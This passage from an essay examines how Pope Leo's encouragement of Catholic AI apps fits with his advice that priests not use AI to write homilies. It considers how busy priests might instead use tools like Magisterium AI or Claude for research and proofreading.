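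None of these plans is a rule for priests, and the training is for bishops. Cantú took *Magnifica Humanitas* as a guide and called for "neither naïve enthusiasm nor unfounded fear". *Church emphasizes AI isn't human* (Collins, 2026) reports that he also told the bishops that no algorithm can replace the breath God gives to humanity. Few Catholics would disagree with either statement, but they offer little help to an American priest deciding whether to let Claude outline his homily. For now he has to rely on his own judgement and any rules his bishop has set.

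### Spreading the Gospel with AI but preaching without it

Leo told the Builders AI Forum that technology could serve evangelization. Three months later, he told Rome's priests that AI would never be able to share the faith. If evangelizing means sharing the faith, he seems to have asked engineers to use AI for something he thinks it cannot do.

Calling AI a tool does not explain why Leo welcomed it from the engineers but discouraged it among the priests. A tool can help believers share their faith without having faith itself, as a radio transmitter does when it carries Mass to people in hospital, but a priest could defend an AI draft the same way.

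A better test is what would happen without the AI. Someone who has never met a priest and wonders about baptism at two in the morning may have only an app to ask. At Sunday Mass the priest is already there, and the Church asks him to spend part of his week preparing to speak. If AI does this for him, it replaces preparation his parishioners would otherwise have had from him. On this view, Leo can consistently encourage the app and discourage the AI-drafted homily.

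The distinction does not work in every case. A priest with six village churches and a funeral on Saturday may have almost no time to prepare. For him an AI draft also fills a gap, because his parishioners might otherwise hear a few tired remarks. Leo's advice is weakest for such a priest, unless one thinks that even tired remarks from a man who has prayed over the Gospel share more faith than a polished text he has barely read.

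Developers of Catholic AI recognise part of the problem. Matthew Sanders, one of the forum's organisers, told Catholic News Service that the faith involves more than imparting truth and has a "pastoral, human dimension". He said many people first meet Catholic teaching through apps such as Hallow or Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about it. He wanted to help them move on from the app to a community where they can see how people live the faith. A newcomer who did so and then heard a chatbot's homily at Mass would still be getting Catholic teaching from software, probably without knowing it.

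The forum conflicts more awkwardly with paragraph 140 of the encyclical, where Leo worries that quick answers will extinguish the desire to ask questions. An app that explains the Trinity in ten seconds poses this danger even if its doctrine is sound. Its developers could reduce the danger by having it ask the user a question in return, or send him to a passage of Scripture, before it explains anything. The pupils in Turkey who got hints instead of answers avoided the harm that plain ChatGPT did to their classmates. But people in a hurry may well prefer an app that answers immediately.

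Leo's message to the forum in November makes it more likely that his February advice was aimed at priests who let AI write their homilies, even though writing "with" AI covers other uses too. He had urged Catholics to build tools that explain the faith, and it would be strange if he then wanted priests, of all people, not to consult them. A priest might, for example, use Magisterium AI to find what the Church Fathers wrote about the Transfiguration, and then write his own homily.

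Crux, the Catholic news site, already works this way. Collins writes that it uses Claude to proofread and check facts in many of its articles but never to write them, and that people always make the final decisions. A priest could do the same with his homilies, as long as he also finds the theme himself.
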